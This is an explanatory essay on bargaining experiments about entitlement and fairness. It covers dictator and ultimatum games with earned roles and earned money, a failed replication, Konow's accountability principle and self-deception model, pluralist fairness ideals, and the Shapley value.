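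The conclusion about fair procedures is weaker still, because no group faced an unfair one. Schurter and Wilson acknowledge that students who were told nothing may have assumed that the experimenters had treated them impartially. In that case, both the die-roll group and the unannounced group believed they had an equal chance, and the experiment shows only that announcing a lottery adds nothing. Hoffman and colleagues had suggested that, because people use lotteries to distribute hunting permits and basketball seats fairly, random roles may encourage participants to treat each other fairly. A proper test would include a group whose members all knew the roles were rigged.

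Hoffman and colleagues compared quiz winners with students who were told nothing about how they got their roles, and silence might have affected people differently from an open lottery. Schurter and Wilson's results ease this concern, because their dictators gave almost the same amount whether they got the role by open lottery or without explanation.

Seniority is also an unusual kind of merit. Schurter and Wilson chose it because universities often give older students priority for housing, courses and parking. A student might regard her credits as an achievement, which would make the role an earned entitlement, or her seniority as a status that brings privileges, which is closer to a prior right. The dictators' behaviour gives little sign that they were weighing their own achievements. Those with more credits did not keep noticeably more, and those with higher quiz scores did not give less.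 Being in the top half may have mattered more than how much they had done to get there.

One graduate student ended up in the seniority group and reported only his graduate credits. Graduate students can't accumulate as many credits as undergraduates, so an undergraduate became his dictator and gave him nothing. He complained to the experimenters. Although he, like every participant, had clicked a button agreeing to take part, he did not accept that credits measured what he deserved.

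### What the responder has to accept

A dictator can act on her own view of her claim, but a proposer in an ultimatum game also has to consider whether the responder shares it. Hoffman and colleagues write her problem as choosing the offer X that maximises

u(M − X) × F(X),

where M is the sum to divide, u is the value she places on what she keeps, and F(X) is the probability, in her judgement, that the responder will accept.

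Suppose the proposer cares only about money, is indifferent to risk, and is deciding whether to offer $4 or $3 out of $10. If the responder accepts, she keeps $6 after offering $4 and $7 after offering $3, so the lower offer pays more on average if responders accept it more than about 86% as often as the higher one. If they accept $4 in 95% of cases and $3 in 80%, she can expect $5.70 from offering $4 and $5.60 from offering $3, so she should offer $4. Now suppose responders respect her for winning the quiz, and acceptance of $3 rises to 90%. Offering $3 is then worth $6.30, so she should offer $3.

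A selfish proposer who wins the quiz has reason to offer less only if she expects responders to accept less. If she expects this and is wrong, responders reject more of her offers and both people lose money. In a negotiation that needs everyone's agreement, an entitlement that only its holder recognises can therefore be worse than having no entitlement.

*Entitled Women* (Demiral and Mollerstrom, 2017) reports that rejection rates in the 1994 study did not differ significantly between earned and random roles. Proposers who had earned the role made lower offers, and responders may have accepted these out of respect for the earned role. Alternatively, proposers with random roles may have been offering more than responders required. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to find out the lowest offer each responder would accept.

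Demiral and Mollerstrom ran an ultimatum game with 128 students at George Mason University in February 2016. Everyone first spent five minutes adding up two-digit numbers for 25 cents per correct answer. In half of the sessions the better performer in each pair became the proposer, and in the other half a computer chose the proposer at random. The proposer offered a split of $20 while the responder stated the minimum she would accept, and the deal went through if the offer met that minimum.

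| Average amounts out of $20 | Random role | Earned role |
|---|---|---|
| Offers by all proposers | $8.29 | $7.36 |
| Offers by women | $8.44 | $6.57 |
| Offers by men | $8.13 | $7.95 |
| Proposers' guesses of the responder's minimum | $5.29 | $4.79 |
| Responders' actual minimum | $4.77 | $5.03 |

Proposers who had earned their role offered 93 cents less on average, but responders did not lower the minimum offer they would accept. If anything, they raised it slightly, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

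Responders, like proposers, rated people who had earned the role as more deserving of it and thought a fair division would give those people more. Male and female proposers who had earned the role both put their own fair share at about $12, compared with between $10 and $11.50 when the role was assigned at random. So responders apparently recognised the winner's claim but would not accept less because of it. These responses are consistent because the lowest offer a responder will accept can be well below what she considers fair. Someone who would refuse anything under $5 can change her idea of a fair share from $9 to $8 and still refuse the same offers.

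### An effect that did not replicate

The 2017 draft attributed the fall in offers entirely to women, who offered $1.87 less when they had earned the role, while men's offers barely changed. Demiral and Mollerstrom suggested that women respond more to social cues, and that stronger feelings of entitlement might help close the gender gap in pay negotiations. Women who won the role also became more confident about their arithmetic. Women in the random groups thought they had done about as well as everyone else, while those who won the role believed they had solved 2.5 more problems than the others. Some of this difference was reasonable, since the winners had just learned that they had beaten someone.

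In 2018, Demiral and Mollerstrom replaced the draft with a corrected version, *The entitlement effect in the ultimatum game*, which drew the opposite conclusion. By the time the journal article appeared under the same title (Demiral and Mollerstrom, 2020), they had run three experiments, two in the laboratory and one online, with more than 1,250 participants. They had set out to study gender, but they could not replicate the entitlement effect in any of the three.

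Their abstract gives no reason for the correction. The 2017 result was fragile even as first reported, and a stricter reading alone could have changed the conclusion. The overall drop in offers had a p-value of 0.050 on one test and 0.155 on another that adjusted for arithmetic scores and attitudes to risk. The average offers imply that only about 15 women were proposers in each group, and the difference between women's and men's reactions was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.089). Schurter and Wilson had found a difference in the other direction. Men gave significantly less than women in their two merit groups combined, but not in the other two groups. Small subgroups can easily produce contradictory patterns like these.

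Low statistical power probably doesn't explain the failure to replicate, because the new study was far larger than the original. Hoffman and colleagues had 24 pairs in each cell whose size they report. An ordinary comparison of averages between two such groups reliably detects only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. If half of the 1,250 participants were proposers, divided equally between earned and random roles, the pooled data could reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, or around 60 cents in $20, judging by how much offers varied in 2016. A smaller effect might still exist, but it would matter little to most bargains.

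Small samples could also explain why the original study found an effect. Suppose earning the role lowers offers by 0.2 standard deviations. Two groups of 24 would then produce a significant result only about one time in ten, and in those cases the measured effect would be at least 0.57 standard deviations, nearly three times the true size. Researchers who publish mainly significant results will therefore tend to report an effect much larger than the real one.

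Differences in design are harder to rule out. Demiral and Mollerstrom list several in the 2017 draft and consider how they formed pairs the most important. They matched the first-ranked student with the second and the third with the fourth, so that proposers in the two groups would have similar ability. As a result, those who earned the role had solved only 0.7 more problems than their responders on average, whereas every winner in the original study had finished six places above her partner. A narrow win may create a weaker claim, but participants never learned how close the contest had been, and the winners still felt more deserving.

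They also had everyone do the arithmetic, including people who then received a random role. As in Feltovich's experiment, this holds the work constant, but it may shrink the difference between the groups. Proposers with random roles rated themselves above 7 out of 10 for deserving the position, so the contest had limited room to raise that rating. In the original experiment, only the contest group took a quiz and was paid for it, which may partly explain the effect.

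The full anonymity of the 1994 study, which the draft also mentions as a difference, can't explain the ultimatum results, because Hoffman and colleagues used it only in dictator games. Presenting the game as a sale doesn't explain much either, since their quiz significantly affected ultimatum offers only when students simply divided $10. The statement that the winners had "earned the right" is a more plausible explanation. An experiment that assigns the role by performance but doesn't include those words may leave out the most influential part of the original instructions.

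The effect seemed well established before the failed replications. The 2017 draft describes it as widely replicated and cites five later studies, but at least four of them study dictator games. Evidence that earning makes dictators less generous is not evidence that responders will accept less.

The difference between the two games may be enough to reconcile most of the results. A dictator who feels entitled, or who has found an excuse, can keep more at no risk. A proposer who does the same risks losing everything, and in the one experiment that directly measured the lowest offers responders would accept, those minimums were no lower when the proposer had earned the role. Proposers who understood this had no financial reason to offer less. This explanation also fits Feltovich's finding that people make more use of disagreement payoffs they have earned. They still have that money if the talks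 fail, while a proposer whose offer is refused gets nothing.

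## Earning the money that is divided

The quiz winners in Hoffman and colleagues' experiments had earned authority over $10 but had done nothing to produce it. In a later group of experiments, participants work for the money itself before anyone divides it. This gives the worker a stronger claim, because without her work there would usually be less to divide. Having participants earn the money also answers an objection to the classic games. As *Windfalls versus earnings* points out, most of what we have in daily life is earned, so games played with windfall money may reveal little about people's motives outside the laboratory.

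### Dictators who keep what they earned

In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) had dictators divide money they had earned themselves. *Yours, Mine, and Ours* (Oxoby and Spraggon, 2004), which extended the experiment, reports that they earned it in a 17-question exam. These dictators were more selfish than those in previous studies. Cherry and colleagues found that when the dictators were also completely anonymous, even to the experimenters, 95% gave nothing, as expected of self-interested people.

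Anonymity alone had a much weaker effect. In an experiment Hoffman and others published in 1996, dictators were equally anonymous but divided windfall money, and about 40% of them still gave some away.

The quiz experiments left open whether dictators sincerely think earned money is theirs or only use earning as an excuse to other people, and this comparison helps answer that. An excuse meant for other people should make no difference when nobody can identify the dictator. Yet among anonymous dictators, about 40% gave something when the money was a windfall and 5% when they had earned it. The two figures come from different studies, so we can't be sure how much of the gap is due to earning. Still, a gap this large suggests that many dictators sincerely thought the money was theirs, or at least that they used earning as an excuse to themselves.

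Cherry and colleagues conclude that the assets in a bargain must be legitimate to produce rational behavior. On this view, generosity with windfall money is partly an artefact of the laboratory, and people become self-interested once the money is earned. But the dictators may have been following a norm that whoever earns money gets to keep it. Both explanations predict that dictators will keep what they have earned. If the recipient earned the money, however, a self-interested dictator would still keep everything, while one who follows the norm would hand over much of it.

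### When the recipient did the work

Oxoby and Spraggon tested this on 168 pairs of Canadian students, with dictators and recipients in separate rooms. In one condition, the recipients had 45 minutes to answer 20 questions from graduate admissions tests. They earned $10 for up to 8 correct answers, $20 for 9 to 14, and $40 for 15 or more. Each dictator then had up to ten minutes to look over the exam, learned how much her recipient had earned, and decided how to divide the money. In another condition, the dictators took the exam and divided their own earnings. In the baseline condition, there was no exam, and dictators received $10, $20 or $40 at random.

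This design avoids two problems with the contests for roles. Everyone in the dictators' room became a dictator regardless of her score, so the results can't be due to contest winners being tougher people. The experimenters also never used the word "earned", which may have caused much of the effect in Hoffman and Spitzer's 1985 experiment. But they did tell the dictators that the recipient had "generated" the money.

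| Who earned the money | Sum | Pairs | Average share given | Gave nothing | Gave more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $10 | 20 | 23.5% | 35% | 0% |
| Nobody | $20 | 23 | 20.2% | 26% | 0% |
| Nobody | $40 | 18 | 20.0% | 11% | 0% |
| Recipient | $10 | 16 | 27.5% | 38% | 13% |
| Recipient | $20 | 35 | 46.0% | 3% | 31% |
| Recipient | $40 | 32 | 63.8% | 0% | 63% |
| Dictator | $20 or $40 | 24 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

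None of the dictators who had earned the money gave anything away. But there were only about 24 of them, judging by the total number of pairs, which is too few to show that such people never give. If one in eight such people would give something, a group of 24 would contain no givers about 4% of the time.

When recipients had earned the money, dictators gave them significantly more than in the baseline at $20 and $40, but not at $10. Any recipient could generate $10 by handing in a blank exam, and one who guessed every answer would get about four right. A dictator who saw $10 therefore had no evidence that the recipient had tried, and treated the recipient much like someone who had taken no exam.

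Recipients who generated $10 received $2.75 on average, those who generated $20 received $9.20, and those who generated $40 received about $25.50. Recipients therefore got about 65 cents of each extra dollar when the sum rose from $10 to $20, and about 82 cents when it rose from $20 to $40. In the baseline, they got less than 20 cents in both cases. Dictators seem to have treated the first $10 as a windfall and the money that required real work as mostly the recipient's.

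### Why the reversal is a better test

A dictator who only wants an excuse to be selfish has no reason to give more when the recipient earned the money than when it was a windfall. Dictators who dislike inequality as Fehr and Schmidt describe would divide the money the same way in all three conditions. They would also never give more than half, because each dollar beyond half would leave them a dollar poorer and two dollars further behind the recipient.

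People who think money belongs to whoever worked for it should give less than the baseline when they earned it and more when the recipient did. Averaged over all the sums, dictators gave nothing when they had earned the money, 21% in the baseline, where nobody had, and 49% when the recipient had. In the last condition, 33 of the 83 dictators gave more than half.

Inequality aversion could still explain the larger gifts if dictators deducted the effort of taking the exam from the recipient's share. The most common gift from $40 was $30, or 75%, which left the dictator with $10. A dictator who valued the recipient's effort at $20 would see this as an equal division, with $10 for each. But under this explanation, work still justifies a larger share of the money, which is a desert claim.

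The dictators respected their own claims more than the recipients'. Dictators who had earned the money kept all of it, but when recipients had generated $40, dictators who had contributed nothing gave them less than two thirds of it on average. If the dictators believed that the earner should keep everything, self-interest led them to fall well short of that ideal when the earner was someone else. Some may have sincerely thought that the person with the right to decide should also get a share.

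The test rules out selfishness as an explanation for the larger gifts, but it doesn't rule out gratitude. A recipient who worked hard increased the amount a stranger could take. This resembles a *trust game*, in which one person sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other decides how much to return. Oxoby and Spraggon describe the larger gifts as reciprocity and refer to the dictators' "gratefulness". A grateful dictator may give $25 to thank the recipient for working, without thinking the recipient had any right to the money. Impartial spectators would help here, because they gain nothing from the recipient's work and so have nothing to be grateful for.

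Two thirds of the recipients scored 11 or more, although they knew that a stranger could take everything they earned. Oxoby and Spraggon infer that the recipients expected the dictators to recognise their claim. That is plausible, but students given an exam and 45 minutes may work on it anyway, out of habit or boredom.

### Effort or results

Dictators in this experiment saw how much money the recipient had generated but not how hard she had tried. Someone good at exams could have generated $40 with little effort, and someone else could have struggled for the full 45 minutes to generate $10. So the results don't show whether dictators meant to reward effort or success.

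An earlier experiment in Ruffle's *More is better, but fair is fair* (1998) suggests that people disagree about this. Only the recipients competed to determine how much money there was to divide. By Oxoby and Spraggon's account, they took a general-knowledge quiz, and pairs whose recipient finished in the top half had $10 to divide, while the others had $4. Dictators gave successful recipients 45% on average and unsuccessful ones 23%. When the experimenter set the sum at random, they gave 34%.

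These averages suggest that success helped a recipient about as much as failure hurt her, since each moved the gift by 11 percentage points. But Ruffle concludes that dictators rewarded skilful recipients and punished unskilful ones "only modestly", partly because some dictators thought recipients should be judged by their effort. A recipient who finishes in the bottom half may have tried as hard as anyone. Dictators may also have given different shares of the random $10 and $4 sums, in which case the single average for random sums is a poor benchmark for punishment.

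Recipients who had earned the money received larger gifts in Oxoby and Spraggon's experiment than in Ruffle's. Oxoby and Spraggon suggest two reasons. They used larger amounts, and they paid recipients by the number of correct answers instead of by rank, so a large sum was clearer evidence of effort. A recipient who ranks in the top half may just have had weak competitors.

### Dictators who can also take

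In an ordinary dictator game, giving nothing is the most selfish choice, and some people may give a dollar just to avoid making it. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) also let some dictators take money. The participants were undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Both members of each pair started with $5, and the dictator got another $5, which she could share in steps of 50 cents. In one variation, she could also take $1 of the recipient's money, and in another, up to $5.

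In the last condition, the dictators could again take up to $5, but both the dictators and the recipients had worked for their money. They spent 30 minutes on a task that included sorting mail for a charity's fundraising campaign. The dictators earned $10 and the recipients $5, the same amounts they had in the other conditions.

| Condition | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer | Median transfer |
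|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could only give | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | $1.00 |
| Could take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | $0.00 |
| Could take $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | −$4.50 |
| Could take $5, both had worked | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | $0.00 |

Letting dictators take one dollar from the recipient halved the share who gave anything, although they were still free to give. List argues that participants infer from the available choices which norm applies. Keeping everything looks greedy when they can only give, but can look like some restraint when they can also take.

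This makes the baseline in the other experiments harder to interpret. When dictators give 21% of a windfall, some of this may reflect the choices on offer more than concern for the recipient. If so, earning the money may remove the expectation that they share without making them care less about the other person. Gifts of more than half are harder to explain this way, because a dictator can avoid looking greedy by giving much less.

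When both people had worked, 66% of the dictators neither gave nor took. Of the 47 dictators, 13 took something, significantly fewer than when nobody had worked. Judging from List's averages, those 13 took about $4 each, so they largely ignored the recipient's claim to her earnings.

These dictators may not have been thinking about desert. Both people had spent half an hour on the task, but the dictator had earned twice as much as the recipient. A dictator who wanted to reward them equally for their time would have handed over $2.50, leaving each with $7.50, yet only 6% gave anything. Most accepted the pay that the experimenter had set. That is closer to respecting an entitlement created by a rule than to working out what each person deserved. Since both people's money became earned at the same time, we also can't tell how much of the change came from the recipient's work and how much from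 the dictator's.

Dictators also leave recipients somewhat more when the recipients simply hold the money at the start. In a *taking game*, the recipient starts with all the money and the dictator decides how much to take. In *Taking games*, Flage (2025) pooled 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions and found that dictators left recipients 35.5% of the money on average, compared with 27.5% in ordinary dictator games. The gap was wider when participants had earned the money.

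Reluctance to take might explain part of Oxoby and Spraggon's result, because a dictator dividing money that the recipient generated may feel that she is taking it. But the average difference in Flage's data is 8 percentage points, whereas Oxoby and Spraggon's recipients gained 26 points when they had generated $20 and 44 points when they had generated $40. Dictators also divided the money of recipients who had generated $10, and those recipients gained almost nothing. So reluctance to take can't be the main explanation, unless it depends on how much work the recipient seems to have done.

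### What happens when the studies are pooled

Wider research supports the main findings in both directions. In their meta-analysis, *Unearned endowment and charity recipient lead to higher donations*, Umer, Kurosaki and Iwasaki (2022) conclude that dictators are more generous with money they did not earn. Flage finds that dictators in taking games take less when the recipient earned the money. These results make it unlikely that the pattern comes from one unusual exam or group of students.

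But a pooled estimate for "earned money" can mislead if it doesn't separate cases by who earned it. Oxoby and Spraggon's dictators gave 0% of what they had earned and 49% of what the recipient had earned. An equally weighted average of the two groups would be about 25%, close to the baseline of 21%, and we would conclude that earning hardly matters when it had a large effect in each direction. Including studies in which both people worked, such as List's, would make the estimate even harder to interpret.

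Meta-analyses also compare experiments that differ in many ways at once. Engel's 2011 study of dictator games used multiple regression to estimate the effect of one feature while holding others constant. This works only if the analyst records the right features and they vary separately. If most experiments with earned money also guaranteed anonymity, as in the condition where 95% of Cherry and colleagues' dictators gave nothing, the regression would have little information to separate the effect of earning from the effect of anonymity.

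How an analyst codes a single feature can affect the findings. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined Engel's *Dictator games* (2011) and found that its results generally held up, except for the estimated effect of letting dictators also take money. Engel had reported no statistically significant effect, but they found one that was significant and large enough to matter, as List's experiment would suggest.

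### Whether the other side accepts the claim

In an ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offer, so her views about the earner's claim can affect the result, unlike in a dictator game, where she has no say. If a proposer earned the whole $20 and offers $6, a responder who believes in equal shares will think she is $4 short. One who believes shares should match contributions will see the $6 as a gift, because she contributed nothing, and will have no fairness reason to reject it.

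When the proposer earned only the role, a belief in proportional shares gives less guidance, because neither person produced the $20. This could help explain why Demiral and Mollerstrom's responders agreed that contest winners deserved more but would not accept a smaller offer from them. Barber and English (2019) conclude in *The origin of wealth matters* that "equity norms trump equality norms" in the ultimatum game when the money is earned. An equity norm ties a person's share to what she put in. If responders share that norm, a proposer who earned the money has a better chance of keeping more of it than one who only won the right to propose.

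Responders might still have the same lowest acceptable offer, however, as they did in Demiral and Mollerstrom's study. A responder who accepts any offer of $6 or more out of $20 may think the proposer deserves the other $14, or may think an even split is fair but be willing to put up with less. A direct test would compare responders' lowest acceptable offers when the proposer earned the money and when it was a windfall.

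Ruffle also ran an ultimatum version of his experiment, in which the responder's performance determined the sum. A proposer might offer a successful responder more out of respect for her success, or because someone who helped produce the money seems likely to reject a low offer. Ruffle concludes that offers to skilful responders came from a taste for fairness, not from strategy. The dictator results make this plausible, because dictators gave skilful recipients 45% even though the recipients could not refuse. Proposers in ordinary ultimatum games usually offer 40 to 50%, so fear of rejection could have added little.

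Unskilful responders may benefit more from being able to refuse. Dictators gave them 23%, and an offer that low runs a serious risk of rejection in an ordinary ultimatum game. A proposer who wants to give that little therefore has a selfish reason to offer more, and Ruffle found that proposers adapted to the change in rules. The power to refuse can thus protect people with a weak claim to the money, while those with a strong claim may get a good share without it.

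## Dividing what two or more people produced

In Oxoby and Spraggon's experiment, one person answered all the questions, so it was clear who had produced the money. When two people contribute, each has a claim, and they may disagree about the size of each claim. Suppose Ann and Ben each fill ten envelopes, but for no particular reason Ann earns 75 cents per envelope and Ben earns 25. They pool their earnings, which come to $10. Ann brought in $7.50 of it, but she did no more work than Ben.

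### Shares that follow what people control

The economist James Konow thinks most people would give Ann and Ben $5 each. Under his *accountability principle*, people's shares should be proportional to the things they can control that affect production, such as how many envelopes they fill. Things that they cannot reasonably influence, such as an arbitrary pay rate, should make no difference. If two people fill x1 and x2 envelopes and earn Y together, the fair share of the first person is

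x1/(x1 + x2) × Y.

If Ann had filled 12 envelopes and Ben 8, with both earning 50 cents for each, she would deserve $6 of their $10.

In *Fair Shares*, Konow (2000) tested the principle on 360 students at Loyola Marymount University. Working in separate rooms, anonymous partners folded letters and put them into envelopes. In one version, everyone earned 50 cents per letter and had five minutes, so partners earned different amounts only if one completed more letters. In the other version, everyone had time to finish ten letters, but one partner earned 55 to 75 cents per letter and the other 25 to 45. The instructions described this difference as completely arbitrary. In some sessions, one of the partners then divided the pair's earnings, acting as dictator. In others, an impartial spectator divided them for a fixed fee.

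| Who divided the money | What differed between partners | Decisions | Fair share under the principle | Average share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectator | Letters completed | 24 | 49.1% | 49.4% |
| Spectator | Pay per letter | 24 | 50.0% | 50.8% |
| Dictator | Letters completed | 24 | 51.6% | 64.4% |
| Dictator | Pay per letter | 36 | 50.0% | 59.2% |

The shares in the table are those of the dictator or, where a spectator decided, of the partner in the equivalent position.

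The spectators' individual decisions fit the principle as well as their averages do. When only the pay differed, 21 of the 24 split the money exactly evenly. When the number of letters differed, a person whose share of the letters was 10 percentage points higher received about 9 points more of the money. Only 11 of these 24 spectators chose exactly proportional shares, possibly because the form they filled in listed how much each partner had earned. Konow suspected that some spectators avoided copying these figures because it seemed too obvious. When he gave new spectators a form that listed each partner's letters but only the pair's total earnings, 79% chose exactly proportional shares.

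The two versions together suggest that most spectators were following something like the accountability principle, though neither version could establish this by itself. When everyone earned 50 cents per letter, a spectator who thinks people should keep whatever they produce would also have divided the money in proportion to letters. But if many spectators had held that view, they would have given the better-paid partner more when everyone completed ten letters. A spectator who always prefers equal shares would also have split the money evenly in that version, but if many had held that preference, they would have ignored the number of letters when everyone earned the same rate.

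Konow's result has two possible weaknesses. Describing the pay difference as completely arbitrary may have prompted spectators to ignore it, much as the word "earned" may have prompted Hoffman and Spitzer's controllers to keep the money. The number of letters a person can finish in five minutes also depends partly on dexterity, which she may not control. Spectators had no information about dexterity, so they could only treat the number of letters as a measure of effort.

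### Believing that more is fair

The dictators broadly agreed with the spectators about what mattered, but they took more for themselves. Across both versions, 45% took exactly their fair share, 45% took more and 10% took less. When the number of letters differed, dictators took an average of 68 cents more for each extra dollar of their fair share.

Someone who takes too much may know that it is unfair, or she may have persuaded herself that it is fair. Konow's model allows for both. Let e be the amount that a dictator would think fair if she had no stake, b the amount she comes to believe is fair, and y the amount she takes. She chooses b and y to maximise

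v(y) − D(y − b) − C(b − e),

where v is the value of the money to her. D is her discomfort at taking more than she believes is fair, and C is the cost of deceiving herself, including the effort of finding arguments. Both D and C start at zero and rise ever more steeply. The first small step away from an honest belief therefore costs her almost nothing. If she is already taking more than she thinks fair, that step also reduces her discomfort, so she will deceive herself at least a little unless she finds it unbearable.

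Konow could estimate e from the spectators and observe y directly, but he also needed to measure b. He therefore gave the 36 dictators from the unequal-pay version a second decision without warning. They divided the earnings of two strangers, one paid at the dictator's own high rate and the other at her partner's low rate. The dictators had nothing to gain from this decision, so those who had knowingly taken too much before should now split the money evenly. Those who had convinced themselves that higher pay justified a larger share should favour the better-paid stranger.

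On average, the dictators gave the better-paid stranger 55.8%, significantly more than the 50.8% that spectators gave (p = 0.006). The model could account for both decisions made by 31 dictators. Of these, 14 split the money evenly both times, 5 took more than half for themselves but treated the strangers equally, and 12 took more than half and also favoured the better-paid stranger. One of the 12 explained, "For some reason I believed that I was getting more money for a reason." Konow estimates that self-deception accounted for 57% of the excess among the 17 who took more than half.

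That estimate depends on very few people. The experimenter could also identify the dictators, so someone who had just taken 70% for herself may have given the better-paid stranger 70% to look consistent. Konow acknowledges this possibility but thinks his measure is more likely to understate self-deception. Almost a quarter of the dictators who took too much doubted that their partners existed, so they could keep the money without feeling unfair and then treat the strangers equally. Excluding them raises the estimate to 71%.

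Dictators with higher pay rates did not take more for themselves. This result fits the model less well, because a larger pay difference should have given them a better excuse to take more. They did give more to the better-paid stranger.

Under the model, the contests in which winners became dictators can be read differently. In Konow's view, winning and then hearing from a professor that they had earned the role made it easier for winners to deceive themselves. A winner could then sincerely believe her own excuse. So a person's sincerity about her claim is weak evidence that an impartial person would accept it.

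### Three fairness ideals

Konow wanted to know how far one principle could explain what people consider fair, whereas Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, assumed that people hold different principles and estimated how common each one is. They recruited 96 first-year students at the Norwegian School of Economics and Business Administration and gave each of them 300 kroner, about $50. Participants could invest 0, 100 or 200 kroner in each of two games and keep the rest. A random draw determined whether a participant's investments doubled or quadrupled. In each game, participants learned what their partner had invested and earned, and then each proposed how to divide the total. One randomly chosen proposal from the two games, either the participant's own or her partner's, determined her payment.

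Let q1 and q2 be the two investments and a1 and a2 the numbers by which they are multiplied. The total is X = a1q1 + a2q2. Cappelen and colleagues compared three views of how much the first person should get:

- A *strict egalitarian* thinks she should get half, X/2.
- A *libertarian* thinks she should get what her own investment produced, a1q1.
- A *liberal egalitarian* thinks she should get a share in proportion to her investment, X × q1/(q1 + q2). This is Konow's accountability principle with investments in place of letters.

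Suppose the first person invests 200 kroner, which quadruples, and the second invests 100, which doubles. They produce 800 and 200, or 1,000 in total. A strict egalitarian would give the first person 500 kroner, a libertarian would give 800 and a liberal egalitarian would give 667. The table compares this case with four others.

| Investments | Multipliers | Total | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
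|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | 4 and 4 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 200 and 100 | 4 and 4 | 1,200 | 600 | 800 | 800 |
| 200 and 200 | 4 and 2 | 1,200 | 600 | 800 | 600 |
| 200 and 100 | 4 and 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 800 | 667 |
| 200 and 100 | 2 and 4 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 533 |

The average offer in an experiment like this cannot show which ideal people hold. In the fourth row, a liberal egalitarian would offer her partner 333 kroner as the first person and 667 as the second, an average of half the total. Offers under the other two ideals also average half the total. Cappelen and colleagues therefore had to examine how offers changed with the investments and multipliers.

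### Separating the ideal from selfishness

Participants offered their partners 27% of the total on average. They offered nothing in 31% of cases and exactly half in 27%. To separate selfishness from a sense of entitlement, Cappelen and colleagues assumed that each participant weighs money against fairness. In slightly different notation, someone who takes y and thinks m is her fair amount has utility

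c·y − w(y − m)²/(2X),

where c is the weight she places on money and w the weight she places on fairness. Because the second term is squared, a small departure from her ideal bothers her little and a large one bothers her much more. Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives

y = m + (c/w)X.

So she takes what she thinks is fair plus a fixed fraction of the total, up to the whole amount. The estimated fraction is about 0.13 for the median participant. If she thinks half of 1,000 kroner is fair, she would like to take about 630. A libertarian with the same weights who had produced 800 of the 1,000 would like to take about 930.

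Cappelen and colleagues then estimated the mix of ideals and weights that best explained all 190 usable offers, allowing for some random error. They classed 43.5% of participants as strict egalitarians, 38.1% as liberal egalitarians and 18.4% as libertarians. Dropping any of the three ideals made the model fit clearly worse. They also estimated that about 35% of participants gave fairness so little weight that they would usually keep everything, another 35% acted mostly in line with their ideal, and the remaining 30% compromised between their ideal and keeping everything.

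These percentages are quite uncertain. From the standard errors, the 95% ranges are roughly 26 to 61% for strict egalitarians, 21 to 55% for liberal egalitarians and 5 to 31% for libertarians. We also can't infer most participants' ideals directly from their choices, because 75 of the 96 offered less than any of the three ideals would require. The estimates depend on the assumed trade-off between money and fairness, although the shares changed by only a few percentage points when Cappelen and colleagues tried several alternatives.

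Strict egalitarians seem much more common here than among Konow's spectators, most of whom gave more to whoever completed more letters. One reason may be that investing more in a game was a weak basis for a desert claim. Of the 96 participants, 85 invested all 300 kroner, and they were evenly divided between those who put 200 in the first game and those who put 200 in the second. Someone who invested 200 in one game had usually invested 100 in the other, so she had risked no more overall than her partner. A participant who realised this might reasonably have ignored the difference, even if she would have rewarded someone for working harder.

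### Choosing the ideal that pays best

When the ideals imply different divisions, a participant can choose the one that pays her most. In the fourth row of the table, the first person gains most from the libertarian ideal and the second from the strict egalitarian one. Two people who choose this way can both sincerely appeal to fairness and still fail to agree.

Cappelen and colleagues checked whether participants chose whichever fairness ideal was most profitable for them. Participants who always did so could justify taking 59.3% on average when the ideals disagreed, compared with 50% when all three recommended an even split. The share participants actually took rose only from 71% to 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). The model also fitted participants with high and low multipliers about equally well, which would be surprising if each group had favoured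 the ideal that suited it. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that some people may have chosen their ideals opportunistically, but that opportunistic choice was not widespread.

The comparison of 71% with 73% is weaker evidence than it looks. The ideals agreed in only 44 decisions, and given how much offers varied, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 9. About 30% of participants also took everything in both situations, so they could not take more when they had a better excuse. Konow's dictators gave the better-paid stranger about 5 points more than impartial spectators did, and Cappelen and colleagues could easily have missed a bias of that size.

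The two experiments are therefore compatible. Konow could measure the bias directly because he compared people who had a stake with people who did not, whereas everyone in the Norwegian experiment had one. If self-interest shifted some participants' ideals, the estimated shares describe the ideals people act on when their own money is involved, which may differ from those they would recommend to others.

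### Contributions that have value only together

In both experiments, the total was the sum of what each person produced, but often it isn't. If one person has a bicycle frame and another has the wheels, neither part is worth much without the other. We then can't say how much of the bicycle's value each person produced, so we can't apply the libertarian ideal directly. Comparing effort may not help either, since one person's part may be much easier to replace.

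*Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020), a working paper, uses the example of three musicians who can earn $900 as a trio. Musicians 1 and 2 could earn $800 as a duo, 1 and 3 could earn $600, and 2 and 3 could earn $400. None can earn anything alone.

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total. Suppose the musicians join one at a time, and each receives her *marginal contribution*, the amount her arrival adds to what the group can earn. If they join in the order 1, 2, 3, musician 1 adds nothing, musician 2 adds $800, and musician 3 adds the last $100. These amounts depend on the order, so the *Shapley value* is each person's average marginal contribution over all possible orders.

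| Order of joining | Musician 1 adds | Musician 2 adds | Musician 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | $0 | $800 | $100 |
| 1, 3, 2 | $0 | $300 | $600 |
| 2, 1, 3 | $800 | $0 | $100 |
| 2, 3, 1 | $500 | $0 | $400 |
| 3, 1, 2 | $600 | $300 | $0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | $500 | $400 | $0 |
| Average | $400 | $300 | $200 |

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies all four of these conditions: the group pays out the whole total; two people who would add the same amount to every group get the same share; someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing; and if the same people carry out two projects, each person's share of the combined earnings is the sum of her shares from the separate projects.

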